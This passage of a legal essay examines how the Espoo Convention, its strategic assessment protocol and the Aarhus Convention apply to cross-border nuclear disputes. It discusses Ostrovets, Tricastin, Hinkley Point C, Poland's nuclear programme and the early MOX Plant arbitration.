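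Lithuania also acted outside the Espoo Convention. In 2017 its parliament passed a law to keep the plant's electricity out of the Lithuanian market, and the grid operator stopped commercial electricity trade with Belarus on the day the first reactor started supplying power. In February 2025 the three Baltic states disconnected from the Soviet-era grid they shared with Belarus and Russia. Lithuania also prepares for accidents and smuggling. In October 2026 it held an exercise 30 kilometres from the plant to practise detecting radioactive material and responding to contamination, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026).

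The boycott probably cost Belarus more than any decision under the convention, because it closed off a nearby export market. Lithuania could impose it without a finding by the Committee. But a boycott works only if the state of origin wants to sell something to its neighbour, and this one did not stop the plant either.

Belarus now talks of adding a third reactor. In March, Lithuania submitted a note, the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), complaining that many of its technical questions remain unanswered, including some that its nuclear regulator sent in May 2025. Lithuania wants Belarus to stop operating the plant until independent experts verify that the safety problems are solved. Poland, Estonia and Latvia supported Lithuania at the ministers' meeting, according to Agence Europe's *European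 Commission closely monitoring implementation of nuclear safety recommendations*.

The same note reports that at the end of 2025 Belarus notified Lithuania of a planned store for radioactive waste and named three possible locations. Lithuania sent 27 comments on the proposed scope of the assessment. This looks like an improvement on the handling of the reactors, because notice came while the documents still listed more than one site. But Lithuania cites press reports from August 2025 that Belarus might already have preferred the location nearest Vilnius and begun work at Ostrovets. If those reports are right, Belarus still chose the site before notifying Lithuania.

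### When an old reactor counts as a new activity

Every duty described so far applies only to a "proposed activity", which the convention defines as any activity, or any major change to one, that needs a decision from a competent authority. If a regulator's decision to let an old plant keep running does not fit this definition, the state owes its neighbours no assessment, notice or consultation, however dangerous the plant is. An inquiry commission would not help them, because it can only advise on the likely harm from a proposed activity.

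Suppose A licensed the chlorine plant for forty years in 1985, and in 2025 renewed the licence for twenty more without changing the plant. With a 1 in 50,000 chance of a rupture each year, the renewal exposes B to about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a rupture that it would not otherwise have faced, even though A can say that nothing is new. A would have to notify B of a new plant of the same design, which would create the same risk.

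Many reactors in Europe started operating before the convention took effect in 1997, so their neighbours had no say under it when they were built. The first major dispute over such reactors concerned the Rivne plant in Ukraine. In 2010 Ukraine let the plant's two oldest reactors run for another twenty years without a cross-border assessment, and a Ukrainian environmental group took the matter to the Committee. The Committee found that extending a reactor's life after its original licence had expired was a proposed activity under the convention, even without any construction work. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed this finding in 2014.

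The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result on narrower grounds in July 2019. A 2015 Belgian law had extended the operation of two reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, by about ten years, restarting one that had already shut down. The EU's directive on impact assessment applies to "projects", which normally involve physical works. The court held that the extensions were inseparable from upgrades costing around €700 million, so Belgium should have assessed the law and the works together, including their effects in the Netherlands, before parliament passed the law. The court did not have to decide whether the directive covers an extension without any works. Under the Committee's approach in the Rivne case, the Espoo Convention would still cover such an extension.

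The Committee's approach makes more sense, because otherwise an operator that spent €700 million making an old reactor safer would need an assessment, while one that changed nothing would not.

In December 2020 the parties endorsed non-binding guidance on extending the life of nuclear plants. It leaves states to judge in each case whether an extension amounts to a major change, and it does not treat the expiry of a licence as the only sign of an extension. The latter point matters most for France, where reactors have licences without an end date but must pass a safety review every ten years, as Joint Project's *NGO statement on the procedure for the planned lifetime extension* (2026) explains.

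Tricastin 1, on the Rhône, was the first French reactor licensed to run beyond forty years, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*. The regulator made the decision in June 2023, without a cross-border assessment, and announced it in August. Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Committee found France in breach.

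France can argue that a safety review is not a change to the plant, and that counting each one as a new activity would penalise states that check their reactors regularly. This argument would be good for an ordinary ten-year review but is weaker for the review at forty years, because the regulator set special conditions in 2021 for running this group of reactors beyond that age. If an open-ended licence were enough to avoid the convention, governments would also have a reason to stop putting end dates on licences.

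France has meanwhile begun to notify other states of these reviews, including those for reactors at Chinon, Tricastin and Dampierre. Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026) treats the review of Tricastin 3 and 4 as a lifetime extension under the convention. By June 2026 six French reactors had gone through an assessment, but none of the files examined alternatives, according to Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026). If this is correct, the files are missing the most useful part of an assessment. A forty-year-old reactor cannot be moved, so the main alternative to running it for longer is to close it and get the electricity elsewhere.

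### What the Committee can and cannot compel

The Committee can publish findings, keep a case open for years and require governments to explain themselves. Neither it nor the Meeting of the Parties can halt construction, order a reactor to close, impose a fine or award compensation. The International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal can issue a binding ruling, but under the convention neither can hear a case unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

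National courts can annul a law, which no body under the Espoo Convention can do. After the Doel ruling, Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the 2015 law but kept its effects in place until the end of 2022, to protect the electricity supply while the government carried out the missing assessment. The reactors kept running, as Botnia's mill had after the judgment on the River Uruguay.

The Committee's findings also need political support. The Tricastin finding was due to go to the Meeting of the Parties in Geneva between 1 and 4 December 2026. In a joint statement, campaign groups said they expected France to try to block it (nuclear-news, *Espoo Convention under pressure*, 2026). They counted 13 other French extensions that the Committee had identified as breaking the rules, and mentioned complaints about the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland and two plants in Ukraine. Opponents of nuclear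 power call the Tricastin case a precedent (Janzing, *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1*, 2026).

In *The construction site of the Ostrovets NPP chosen in violation*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the country's foreign minister credited the 2019 decision partly to a united EU position. France's neighbours lack this advantage, because EU members make up more than half of the parties to the Convention and are much easier to unite against Belarus than against France.

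A dispute about Poland raises the same doubt about consistency. The Committee examined whether Poland complied with the convention when it built a barrier in the Białowieża Forest, a protected site on the border with Belarus. In its statements of June 2026, the Council of the European Union justified Polish border defences on security grounds and maintained that article 2(8) covers such projects. But that article only protects a state's rules on keeping information secret and does not exempt whole projects from assessment. Belarus could use the same broad reading to avoid assessing anything it called a matter of national security.

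At the same meeting, Belarus proposed wording for a report on how the convention was working, but the EU feared the text could be used to justify poor compliance. It suggested instead that the parties exchange good practice and, if necessary, write more guidance on unclear provisions. Although Belarus has an obvious interest in describing the rules as vague, guidance on how fully a state must compare alternative sites would still be useful, and would make it harder for another government to defend itself as Belarus did in 2019.

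## Hinkley Point C and the foreign public

The main challenges to Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant in south-west England, came from private groups and individuals in Ireland and Germany, whereas Lithuania's government itself fought the Ostrovets plant for more than a decade. Britain approved Hinkley Point C's two reactors on 19 March 2013 without formally notifying any other state, because it thought a severe accident too improbable to count as a "likely" effect. The case tested what people abroad can claim for themselves when the state of origin does not give notice and their own government does not insist on it.

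### What people abroad can claim

Customary law offers the foreign public little. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice found no duty to consult the people living along the river. Article 13 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles goes further, requiring states to give the public likely to be affected, including people in other states, relevant information about the activity, its risk and the possible harm, and to ascertain their views. People living across the border and downwind of a chlorine plant should therefore learn about its tanks and have a way to comment on them.

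However, A may inform them by whatever means are "appropriate". The article does not set a deadline, require a hearing or specify what A must do with the views it collects. A resident of B cannot enforce it, because the articles create duties between states. Article 15 helps slightly by forbidding A to discriminate by nationality or residence when it gives people access to its courts and other procedures.

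If country A plans a project that could affect country B, the Espoo Convention entitles B's residents only to the same opportunity to participate as A's own residents. If A's residents get two weeks to read the documents, B's residents cannot use this rule to demand six. The right also depends on the convention applying to the project, so if A decides that no significant effect abroad is likely, B's residents get nothing under it.

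The Aarhus Convention, which mostly European governments signed in Denmark in 1998, directly gives individuals and organisations the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Article 3(9), which Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2013) reproduces, forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. Anyone can complain to the convention's Compliance Committee without a government's help.

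*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the committee's main findings. Under article 6 of the convention, authorities must inform "the public concerned" early in the decision-making on a nuclear plant or other listed activity. The committee held that this public includes people on the other side of a border when the potentially affected area crosses it.

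### Britain's decision and the An Taisce case

The site is about 240 kilometres from the Irish coast. The British energy department's annex, *Hinkley Point C Espoo Transboundary Consultation* (BEIS, 2017), reports that the developer identified possible cross-border effects on air, sea water, marine life and radiation levels in its environmental statement. The developer expected none of them to be significant, provided that licensing and monitoring worked. The government used the developer's information, applied what it called a precautionary approach, and concluded that the plant was unlikely to have a significant effect on another European state.

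An Taisce, the National Trust for Ireland, asked the High Court in London to quash the approval because Britain had not consulted the Irish people first, as BBC's *An Taisce Hinkley Point nuclear plant challenge fails* reports. Mrs Justice Patterson dismissed the case on 19 December 2013, according to Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses challenge to Hinkley Point C consent*. An Taisce appealed and lost again in 2014. The appeal centred on the word "likely", according to Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses Hinkley Point case at Court of Appeal*.

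An Taisce argued that an effect was likely unless the government could rule it out on objective evidence. English courts had generally read "likely" to mean a real risk or serious possibility, which is less than a probability but more than a bare possibility. The judges accepted that the minister could treat a severe accident as too remote to meet this test. They also allowed the minister to rely on the nuclear regulator to control risks that the design had not yet fully resolved.

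Relying on the regulator makes sense when a planning authority decides whether to approve a plant, since planners should not have to repeat the work of nuclear engineers. It is much less convincing as a reason not to notify Ireland. If Britain sends no notice because it assumes that its regulator will prevent accidents, Irish experts lose their chance to question that assumption.

### The findings of the two committees

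Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, and Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German member of parliament, took the matter to the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee. Energy Voice reports that the committee wrote to Britain early on about a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". In 2016 the committee found that Britain had failed to discuss the effects of a nuclear accident with the affected public in other countries, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016).

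The following year a UN committee asked Britain to suspend work on the plant until it had established whether notification would still be useful, according to The Independent. Britain did not stop the work. At their meeting in Minsk in June 2017, the parties to the Espoo Convention endorsed none of the proposed decisions on compliance, including the one on Hinkley Point C. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) criticised this outcome for leaving governments without a precedent for building other new plants or extending the lives of old ones.

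The Aarhus committee reached its own findings on 19 June 2017, after a complaint from Germany. It held that Britain had breached article 6(2) because people in Germany had no reasonable chance to learn about the project and how to take part. It also found fault with British law for not clearly requiring authorities to choose means of notice that would reach the public abroad. The committee praised a British rule that lets people register themselves as concerned by a project, but people abroad are unlikely to register if they have not heard of the project.

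The committee had applied similar reasoning to the Czech plant at Temelín. Czech law required notice only to people in municipalities within the plant's 13-kilometre emergency zone. The committee considered this insufficient for an ultrahazardous activity and added that people could not be expected to keep checking a ministry's website. According to Schneider and Andrusevych, such findings bind all parties to the Aarhus Convention once their governments endorse them, as they did with the Hinkley finding.

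The British government replied that it had consulted the public extensively and was confident the plant would have "no significant adverse effect on the environment of any other country". EDF, the French company building the plant, said it had done all the required assessments. Both replies appear in The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention over Hinkley Point*. However, consulting people in Somerset does not address a complaint from Germany, and the company's assessments were of little use to Germans who did not know about them.

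In a reply published by the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, the minister responsible noted that Ireland was not a party to the Aarhus proceedings and had no role in affirming or disputing the findings. A government may have good diplomatic reasons for such caution towards a close neighbour, which is a strong argument for giving individuals their own right to complain.

### Whether "likely" includes improbable disasters

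| | Test | Severe accident at Hinkley Point C |
|---|---|---|
| English courts | A real risk, not a bare possibility | The minister could treat it as too remote |
| Espoo committee | Significant harm that the state cannot rule out | Britain should have notified other states |
| Aarhus committee | The size of the effects if an accident happened, even if the risk is very small | Britain should have informed the public in Germany |
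| 2001 articles | Probability and size of harm combined, including a low probability of disaster | Britain probably owed notice |

These answers do not directly contradict each other, because the English judges decided whether a minister had acted lawfully under domestic rules based on an EU directive, while the committees decided whether Britain had complied with two treaties. The Aarhus committee also had an easier question, because the Aarhus Convention defines the public concerned as people who are affected or likely to be affected by the decision, or who have an interest in it. The committee could therefore protect people in Germany without finding that a nuclear accident was likely.

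The ordinary meaning of "likely" supports Britain's position. Nobody would say that a house is likely to burn down merely because a fire cannot be ruled out. If the Espoo committee's test applies to every conceivable accident, the word would exclude almost nothing, and Britain would have to notify much of Europe of any reactor it planned.

The purpose of the Espoo Convention, however, supports taking severe accidents into account. A reactor in normal operation has little effect on a country 240 kilometres away, so if severe accidents did not count, the convention's entry on reactors would matter mainly near borders. Britain also knew from experience how far fallout can travel. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, more than 2,000 kilometres away, it restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms and lifted the last of these restrictions only in 2012.

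Ireland's radiation protection agency studied the planned British reactors in 2013 and expected normal operation to have no measurable effect. It also modelled severe accidents, with estimated odds of between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 33 million a year, in weather that would carry the fallout to Ireland. Ireland would generally have to restrict food sales or farming after such an accident, and after the rarest, people would also have to stay indoors for a time.

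At these frequencies, each reactor has about a 1 in 830 chance of the most frequent accident over sixty years of operation, and about a 1 in 550,000 chance of the rarest. The chance of harm in Ireland is lower, because the wind usually blows away from Ireland. But Irish economists estimated in 2016 that a nuclear accident in north-western Europe could cost the country between €4 billion and €161 billion.

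The 2001 definition fits such figures better than the word "likely" does, because it includes a low probability of disaster. But it sets no minimum probability, as the example of the chlorine plant's buried tanks showed.

The committees reached the better result on Hinkley Point C. An unnecessary notice requires the state of origin to send some letters, arrange translations and perhaps wait a few months, whereas failing to send a necessary one may leave a whole country unable to check the safety case. The state of origin also still makes the decision after giving notice, so the risk that triggers notice can reasonably be much lower than the risk that would justify refusing a permit.

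But "cannot be ruled out" is too broad if taken literally, since engineers can rule out almost no accident. It would be sensible to limit the duty to accidents that the state's own regulator analyses or prepares for. If Britain requires a company to plan for an accident, it can hardly tell Ireland that the same accident is too unlikely to mention. EU law moved in this direction in 2014, when an amendment to the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive required assessments to cover a project's vulnerability to major accidents.

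### The consultation of 2017

On 28 July 2017, more than four years after the British government approved Hinkley Point C, its energy department (BEIS) wrote to the German environment ministry and invited comments by 20 October. The BEIS letter, *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations* (2017), maintained that Britain had not breached the Espoo Convention and noted that the Minsk meeting had not endorsed the committee's recommendations. It presented the consultation as constructive engagement.

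Germany had twelve weeks, or about 60 working days. In a Portuguese case, the Aarhus committee accepted a period of that length as reasonable for more than 6,000 pages of complex documents. Twelve weeks was therefore probably enough, although the German authorities also had to inform their own public in that time. The more serious problem was that Britain was no longer deciding whether to approve the plant. In an earlier case about Lithuania, the committee had found that meaningful participation is impossible once construction has begun.

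Language was a further obstacle. Britain sent Germany links to a non-technical summary from 2011, an environmental statement in eleven volumes and various background papers. In August 2017 the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS (2017), published a Dutch version of the document explaining why Britain expected no significant effects abroad. The document lists the hamlets nearest the site and covers the combined effects of the new plant and the older stations beside it. The Aarhus committee has held, in a case about Belarus, that a notice of a hearing should appear in the foreign public's language as well as that of the state of origin. Translating eleven volumes would cost much more than translating a notice, however, and the finding does not settle who should pay for it.

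Britain left it to Germany to decide how to consult people there. The Aarhus committee allows this but holds the state of origin responsible for the result, so Britain must either notify the German public itself or make the necessary efforts to ensure that Germany does so effectively. The committee dismissed the complaint that Germany should have run a procedure under article 6 for the British decision, because only Britain could approve the plant and no procedure under the Espoo Convention had begun. If Germany receives formal notice of a project, it should consider how strongly its public cares before declining to take part.

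This arrangement works only if both governments cooperate. Britain cannot simply send officials to hold a public hearing in Munich, and a hearing in Somerset is of little use to most Germans. The Aarhus Convention does not require a hearing if people can comment in writing. A state that holds one must tell the foreign public how it will run, including how people can speak and for how long, because foreign participants are less likely to know the local procedure.

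The authority must also take "due account" of comments. The Aarhus committee expects the final decision to include the comments and explain how the authority treated them, but the public has no veto. In 2017 Britain had no permit decision left to make, but BEIS promised to publish a summary of the comments and respond to any substantial issues. It also said it would consider how its regulators might deal with significant effects abroad if scientific evidence showed that they were likely. This offer was modest because it did not reopen the approval and Britain had already interpreted "likely" to exclude severe accidents.

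### Notice of later British plants

The dispute did not stop Hinkley Point C, but Britain later changed its approach to notification. In the letter of July 2017, it promised to tell Germany about any application for a material change to the plant, even if it expected no significant effects abroad. It also said it would formally consult Germany about Wylfa Newydd, a planned nuclear plant in Wales, once it had accepted the developer's application for examination.

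When the developer applied to build Sizewell C on England's east coast, Britain notified Austria under the Espoo Convention. Environment Agency Austria coordinated an expert review in 2020 that produced questions and preliminary recommendations. Austrian experts could therefore comment before Britain approved the plant, as the German complainants had wanted to do at Hinkley Point C. Britain could notify Austria without changing its view of what "likely" means, because the convention does not prevent a state from giving notice when it believes it has no duty to.

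## The Kiev Protocol and Poland's nuclear programme

Austria was able to comment on Sizewell C before Britain approved it, but Britain had long since decided to build new nuclear plants and had listed Sizewell as a suitable site. Project assessments often come this late. When a developer applies for a permit, a government plan may already have fixed the technology, the scale and the region. The Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, adopted in Kiev in May 2003 as a supplement to the Espoo Convention, requires governments to assess such plans before adopting them. Poland followed this procedure for its first nuclear power programme.

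### What a plan decides in advance

Suppose A's industry ministry adopts a plan for ten chlorine plants. All of them will store liquid chlorine in large tanks, and all will stand in the border valley because it has a railway. When the first company applies for a permit, B can ask for smaller tanks. But A's regulator is unlikely to make the company use a process that stores almost no chlorine, or move to another region, because the ministry has already decided both points.

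Assessing the plants one at a time also hides the total risk, which for ten plants is about ten times that of one. A strategic assessment examines the whole plan, so it should include the total risk and compare the plan with other ways of getting chlorine.

The Protocol entered into force in July 2010. It has a little over thirty parties, fewer than the Espoo Convention. They include the EU and most of its members. Britain has signed but not ratified it. Unlike the Convention, the Protocol is already open to any other UN member, if the parties approve.

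### Which plans the Protocol covers

The United Nations' *Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment* applies to a plan or programme only if laws or administrative rules require it and a public authority prepares or adopts it. The Protocol therefore does not cover a company's private expansion plan or a government strategy that no rule requires.

Assessment is compulsory if a plan is likely to have significant effects on the environment or health, belongs to a listed sector such as energy, industry or transport, and sets the framework for later permits for projects listed in two annexes. The first annex has 17 entries, including nuclear power stations and integrated chemical installations, so it would cover the ten chlorine plants. The second adds 90 more, including breweries, theme parks and ski lifts, but these count only if national law requires an impact assessment for the project.

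Budgets are exempt, as are plans whose sole purpose is national defence or civil emergencies. Because of the word "sole", a government cannot use the defence exemption for an energy plan that merely has some military value. The budget exemption may be wider, because a decision to fund one technology can settle many questions before anyone writes a plan.

### From screening to monitoring

The state first decides whether significant effects are likely from other plans that set a framework for permits, plans covering small local areas and minor changes to existing plans. It must consider how probable, large and reversible the effects would be, and whether they would cross a border. If it decides that no assessment is necessary, it must publish its reasons. This improves on customary law, which lets a state decide that a project is harmless without telling anyone.

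The state then determines what the environmental report must cover. It must consult its environmental and health authorities at this stage and again on the draft plan. The report must describe the likely effects of the plan and of reasonable alternatives, including cumulative effects and effects abroad. It must also describe how the environment would probably develop without the plan, and explain why the state selected those alternatives and what it could not find out.

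The public must be able to comment early, "when all options are open", and the state may not discriminate by nationality or residence. Under article 10, the state of origin must notify an affected state as early as possible before adopting the plan, and send it the draft and the report. This duty applies if the state of origin considers significant cross-border effects likely, or if a state likely to be significantly affected asks for notice. The affected state can therefore raise the matter itself, though the two governments may still disagree about what is likely. If the affected state wants consultations, the two must hold them and arrange for its public and its health and environmental authorities to comment.

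When the state adopts the plan, it must take "due account" of the report and the comments. It must also publish a statement explaining how it did so and why it chose the plan over the alternatives, and give the statement to the states it consulted. Afterwards it must monitor the plan's significant effects and make the results available to its own authorities and the public. It has no separate duty to send the results to the states it consulted.

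The EU has had a similar directive since 2001. According to Avosetta, a group of European environmental lawyers, an official evaluation found that the directive's benefits outweigh its costs. It also found that monitoring is often inadequate and that the lack of a clear definition of "plans and programmes" has made the directive less effective.

### The weaker rule for policies and laws

The firm duties apply only to plans and programmes. For policies and legislation, a state "shall endeavour to ensure" that it considers environmental and health concerns "to the extent appropriate" (article 13).

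| | Plans and programmes | Policies and legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Compulsory if significant effects are likely | The state must try to consider environmental and health concerns |
| Written report with alternatives | Compulsory | No express duty |
| Health authorities | The state must consult them | No express duty |
| Public comment | While all options are open | No express duty, though the state must consider the need for transparency |
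| Affected states | Notice, and talks if they want them | No express duty |
| Reasons for the decision | The state must publish them | No express duty |
| Follow-up | The state monitors the effects | The state reports on how it applies article 13 |

Laws can reasonably be treated differently because parliaments amend bills late and often quickly, and few would accept a rule requiring them to consult foreign governments before voting. This argument is much weaker for a policy that ministers write over several years. The Protocol does not define "policy", so a government may be tempted to put its most important choice in a document with that name and leave the details to a plan.

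A document's title should not decide whether it is a plan, because the definition depends on who requires and adopts the document. If a law requires an energy policy and the policy limits which power stations can later get permits, a neighbouring state has a good argument that the policy is a plan. The government can answer that the policy sets only a general direction and that the framework for permits comes later. The answer depends on how specific the policy's text is.

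### How Poland assessed its programme

In January 2009 Poland's government ordered a nuclear programme that would set the number, size and possible locations of the plants. That November it adopted an energy policy to 2030 that made nuclear power one of the country's main energy goals. The policy had its own strategic assessment, with public consultation, according to *Schriftliche Zusammenfassung einschließlich der Ergebnisse der strategischen Umweltprüfung*, the German version of Poland's closing statement on the programme.

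On 27 November 2010, the economy ministry hired a contractor to prepare the programme's environmental report, and the contractor finished it on 27 December. The ministry opened the Polish consultation three days later. After complaints, it extended the consultation from 21 days to three months. Sixteen organisations took part, and the ministry sorted their comments into 232 topics.

Poland notified ten states on 18 July 2011. The Protocol may not have required this, because it covers only plans whose formal preparation began after it entered into force for the state concerned. Poland gave notice under article 10 anyway, and the EU directive imposed similar duties. Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Slovakia and Sweden chose to take part. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania declined, but asked Poland to notify them when it assessed an actual plant. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine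 also border Poland but were not among the ten, and none was then a party to the Protocol.

Poland at first gave the foreign public 21 days as well. The seven participating states obtained an extension to the end of October. Germany, Austria and Finland then asked for more time, arguing that their residents should have the same opportunity as Poles, and Poland extended the deadline to 4 January 2012.

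During this extension, on 25 November 2011, PGE, the state-controlled power company that wanted to build the first plant, announced three possible sites. One of them, Gąski, was not in the draft programme, so the ministry had to revise the programme and the report, translate the changes into German and English, and ask the seven states to put the documents on public display for another 21 days. Poland handled the change properly, but PGE had published its shortlist before the government finished assessing where plants could go.

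Polish officials met their counterparts from Slovakia, Austria, Germany and Denmark between July and December 2012. Sweden, Finland and the Czech Republic sent written comments and did not want a meeting. The government adopted the programme on 28 January 2014, two and a half years after notifying its neighbours.

### The comments and Poland's answers

Polish and foreign comments were most often about opposition to nuclear power, the economic case, alternatives, reactor accidents, waste and the fuel cycle, and whether Poland would have enough trained staff and a competent regulator. The ministry's answers fill about 265 pages of the closing statement. Two of these answers limited what the neighbours could achieve.

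The first was that the programme did not decide whether Poland should have nuclear power, because the 2009 policy had already done so. The ministry described the choice of energy strategy as Poland's sovereign right, which other states should not question. The ministry was right that Poland's neighbours had no veto, but they could still question the choice. The Protocol requires a state to explain why it chose its plan over the reasonable alternatives. Poland's environmental report examined what would happen without the programme and compared different energy strategies, but the ministry did not treat whether Poland should have nuclear power as an open question.

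The second answer was that many details would have to wait for the later project assessment, in which the ministry promised that everyone interested could take part. Poland had not chosen a reactor, a cooling system or a site, so the report estimated the effects from similar plants elsewhere. That is a fair reason for not giving exact figures at the programme stage. Together, however, the two answers meant that the neighbours could not yet discuss a particular reactor, although it was already too late to discuss whether to build any.

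Questions about accidents were harder to postpone. The ministry said that Poland would build only modern reactors (generation III or III+) and that even a severe accident would affect only the plant's immediate surroundings. It commissioned additional studies of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but did not consider Chernobyl and Fukushima representative of the risk in Poland.

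By contrast, a later study for the Greens in the German parliament modelled a major accident at a plant on the Baltic coast and found that there would probably be more victims outside Poland than inside (reported in Wettengel, 2021, *German government concerned about Polish plans for new nuclear power plants*). The ministry and the study differ mainly over which accidents to consider. The ministry relied on designs meant to keep radioactive material inside the reactor building, while the study assumed a large release. As with Hinkley Point C, a very low probability is not a good reason to leave such an accident out of the talks.

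Wettengel also reports that Germany's environment ministry had notified the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee of its concerns and wanted access to all details of the project. A senior German official said that the government respected Poland's sovereignty over its energy policy but could not rule out effects on Germany. Poland replied that it had included Germany all along. According to UNECE, the Committee also deals with the Protocol, but there is no known finding that Poland breached either treaty over the programme.

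### The assessment of the first plant

The project assessment began in August 2015. Affected states could comment on its scope, which the Polish authorities set in May 2016. The *Table of Responses to Remarks at the Scoping Stage* (2022), by PEJ, the state-owned company developing the plant, answers each comment and gives the chapter that deals with it. Sweden's Kalmar County, for example, did not object to the proposed scope but wanted a precise description of the new plant's specific risks.

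On 16 September 2022 Poland sent the finished report to the affected states. In the accompanying letter, the General Directorate for Environmental Protection (2022) gave them twelve weeks to comment and asked whether they wanted a meeting of experts. The letter included contact addresses for Belarus and Estonia, which had not taken part in the strategic assessment. The plant would have a capacity of up to 3,750 megawatts and stand in one of two areas near the Baltic coast.

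The choices of site and reactor were less open than this suggests. The developer had named Lubiatowo-Kopalino, in the first area, as its preferred site in December 2021. Poland's prime minister announced on 28 October 2022, halfway through the twelve weeks, that the plant would use American AP1000 reactors. Foreign comments could still affect the safety conditions, but they were unlikely to change either choice.

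Poland issued its environmental decision on 19 September 2023. *The delivery of a decision on environmental conditions for a project* (Szweda-Lewandowski, 2023) conveyed it to the affected states on 6 December, eleven weeks later. The Espoo Convention does not set a deadline for sending such decisions.

### What the earlier stage gained

The most useful result was a commitment in the 2014 programme that the developer should compare at least two equally suitable sites, publish the results and hold an initial consultation before choosing one and applying for the environmental decision. Belarus had breached the Espoo Convention partly by failing to justify its choice of Ostrovets, and a rule like Poland's makes that much harder to repeat. The closing statement presents the rule as a result of the strategic assessment but does not attribute it to any particular state's comments.

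The neighbours also learned of the programme eleven years before they received the report on the first plant, and obtained more time, translations and four meetings. Most of the other changes were modest. The ministry corrected errors in the report and added information to the programme on safety rules, staff training and the Fukushima accident. It also asked the developer to consider whether a site would let the plant supply heat as well as electricity. The consultations did not lead Poland to drop nuclear power.

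Although Poland called its 2009 document a policy, it carried out a strategic assessment of that document too. But if the document really was a policy, the Protocol would not have required Poland to consult its neighbours about it. For the governments that joined in 2011, the effect was much the same as if Poland had never assessed it, because they could comment only on how to carry out a decision that Poland no longer treated as open. The simplest remedy would be to apply article 10 to any document that commits a state to building a listed type of project, even if the state calls it a policy.

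### The second plant

A similar question now arises over an update of the programme. The Polish government's draft *Program polskiej energetyki jądrowej*, which refers to events in March 2026, plans for 6 to 9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Construction of the first plant would start in 2028, and its first reactor would begin commercial operation in 2036. For the second plant, the government wants to choose a foreign partner and its technology in 2027 and a site in 2028.

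The draft argues that Poland does not need a new strategic assessment because the candidate sites for the second plant, and therefore the effects, are the same as in the 2014 and 2020 versions. A footnote to this passage is a placeholder for an official decision that the government had not yet received.

The argument has some merit, since the original programme already envisaged two plants and modern reactors. But the Protocol lists size, operating conditions and cumulative effects as well as location. In the original assessment, Poland forecast that the first plant would be ready in 2022. The draft gives 2040 as the expected opening date for the second plant, so much of the evidence will be around thirty years old by then.

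Other companies are planning reactors outside the government's programme. The Generalny Dyrektor Ochrony Środowiska's *Postanowienie* (order) sets the scope of the project assessment for a group of small reactors at Włocławek with a total capacity of up to 2,000 megawatts. If Poland relies on the old assessment for its own plants and assesses the private ones separately, its neighbours may never see an estimate of the combined risk. They can ask under article 10 to be notified of the updated programme, but they need to do so before the government adopts it.

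## The MOX Plant dispute and secret information

Early notice, such as Poland gave its neighbours, is of limited use if the state of origin withholds the decisive figures. The affected state must then trust that state's conclusion, and it can hardly prove that a missing figure matters without seeing it. Ireland faced this problem over a British nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. It brought two arbitrations against Britain, but neither tribunal ruled on whether Britain could keep the figures secret.

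### The missing figures

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, applied in 1993 to build a plant that would blend plutonium and uranium oxides into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. It finished construction in 1996 but still needed permission to operate. Under EU radiation law, the plant's benefits had to outweigh the harm its radiation might do to health.

The award in the first arbitration, *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (United Nations, 2003), describes how Britain applied this test. In February 1997 the European Commission concluded that neither normal operation nor the accidents Britain had described would significantly contaminate Ireland, 184 kilometres away. Britain's Environment Agency later judged the environmental and safety effects "broadly neutral", so the decision depended on the economic case. Ireland wanted to check that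 case because a plant that loses money offers little benefit to justify even a small discharge into the sea.

The agency hired PA Consulting Group to examine BNFL's business case and advise on what to publish. PA removed anything that could help competitors take BNFL's customers or help customers work out its costs, along with details of the quantity, location and movement of plutonium. The public version of December 1997 had boxes describing what kind of information was missing and why, and used words such as "significant" in place of some numbers. The government restored some of the text in 1999. A second firm, Arthur D. Little, reviewed a revised business case in 2001. BNFL objected to the redacted version that the firm proposed to publish, and ministers made the final cuts.

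Ireland listed 14 kinds of missing information, including the plant's capacity, the time needed to reach it, the price of the fuel, expected sales and firm contracts. The list also included the likely number of shipments of plutonium and MOX, which directly affects the risk of an accident at sea.

Britain's concern was reasonable up to a point, since a customer who knew BNFL's costs could push down its prices. But the test that the responsible departments described in 2001 is hard to defend. They withheld information if publishing it would cause unreasonable damage to BNFL's operations "or to the economic case for the MOX plant". Read literally, this let them hide a figure because it showed that the economic case was weak, even though the consultation was meant to help assess that case.

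### The award of 2003

In May 2000 Ireland requested the missing parts of the PA report under article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic. Britain refused, and Ireland began arbitration in June 2001. Ministers approved the plant on 3 October, four weeks before the tribunal had all three members.

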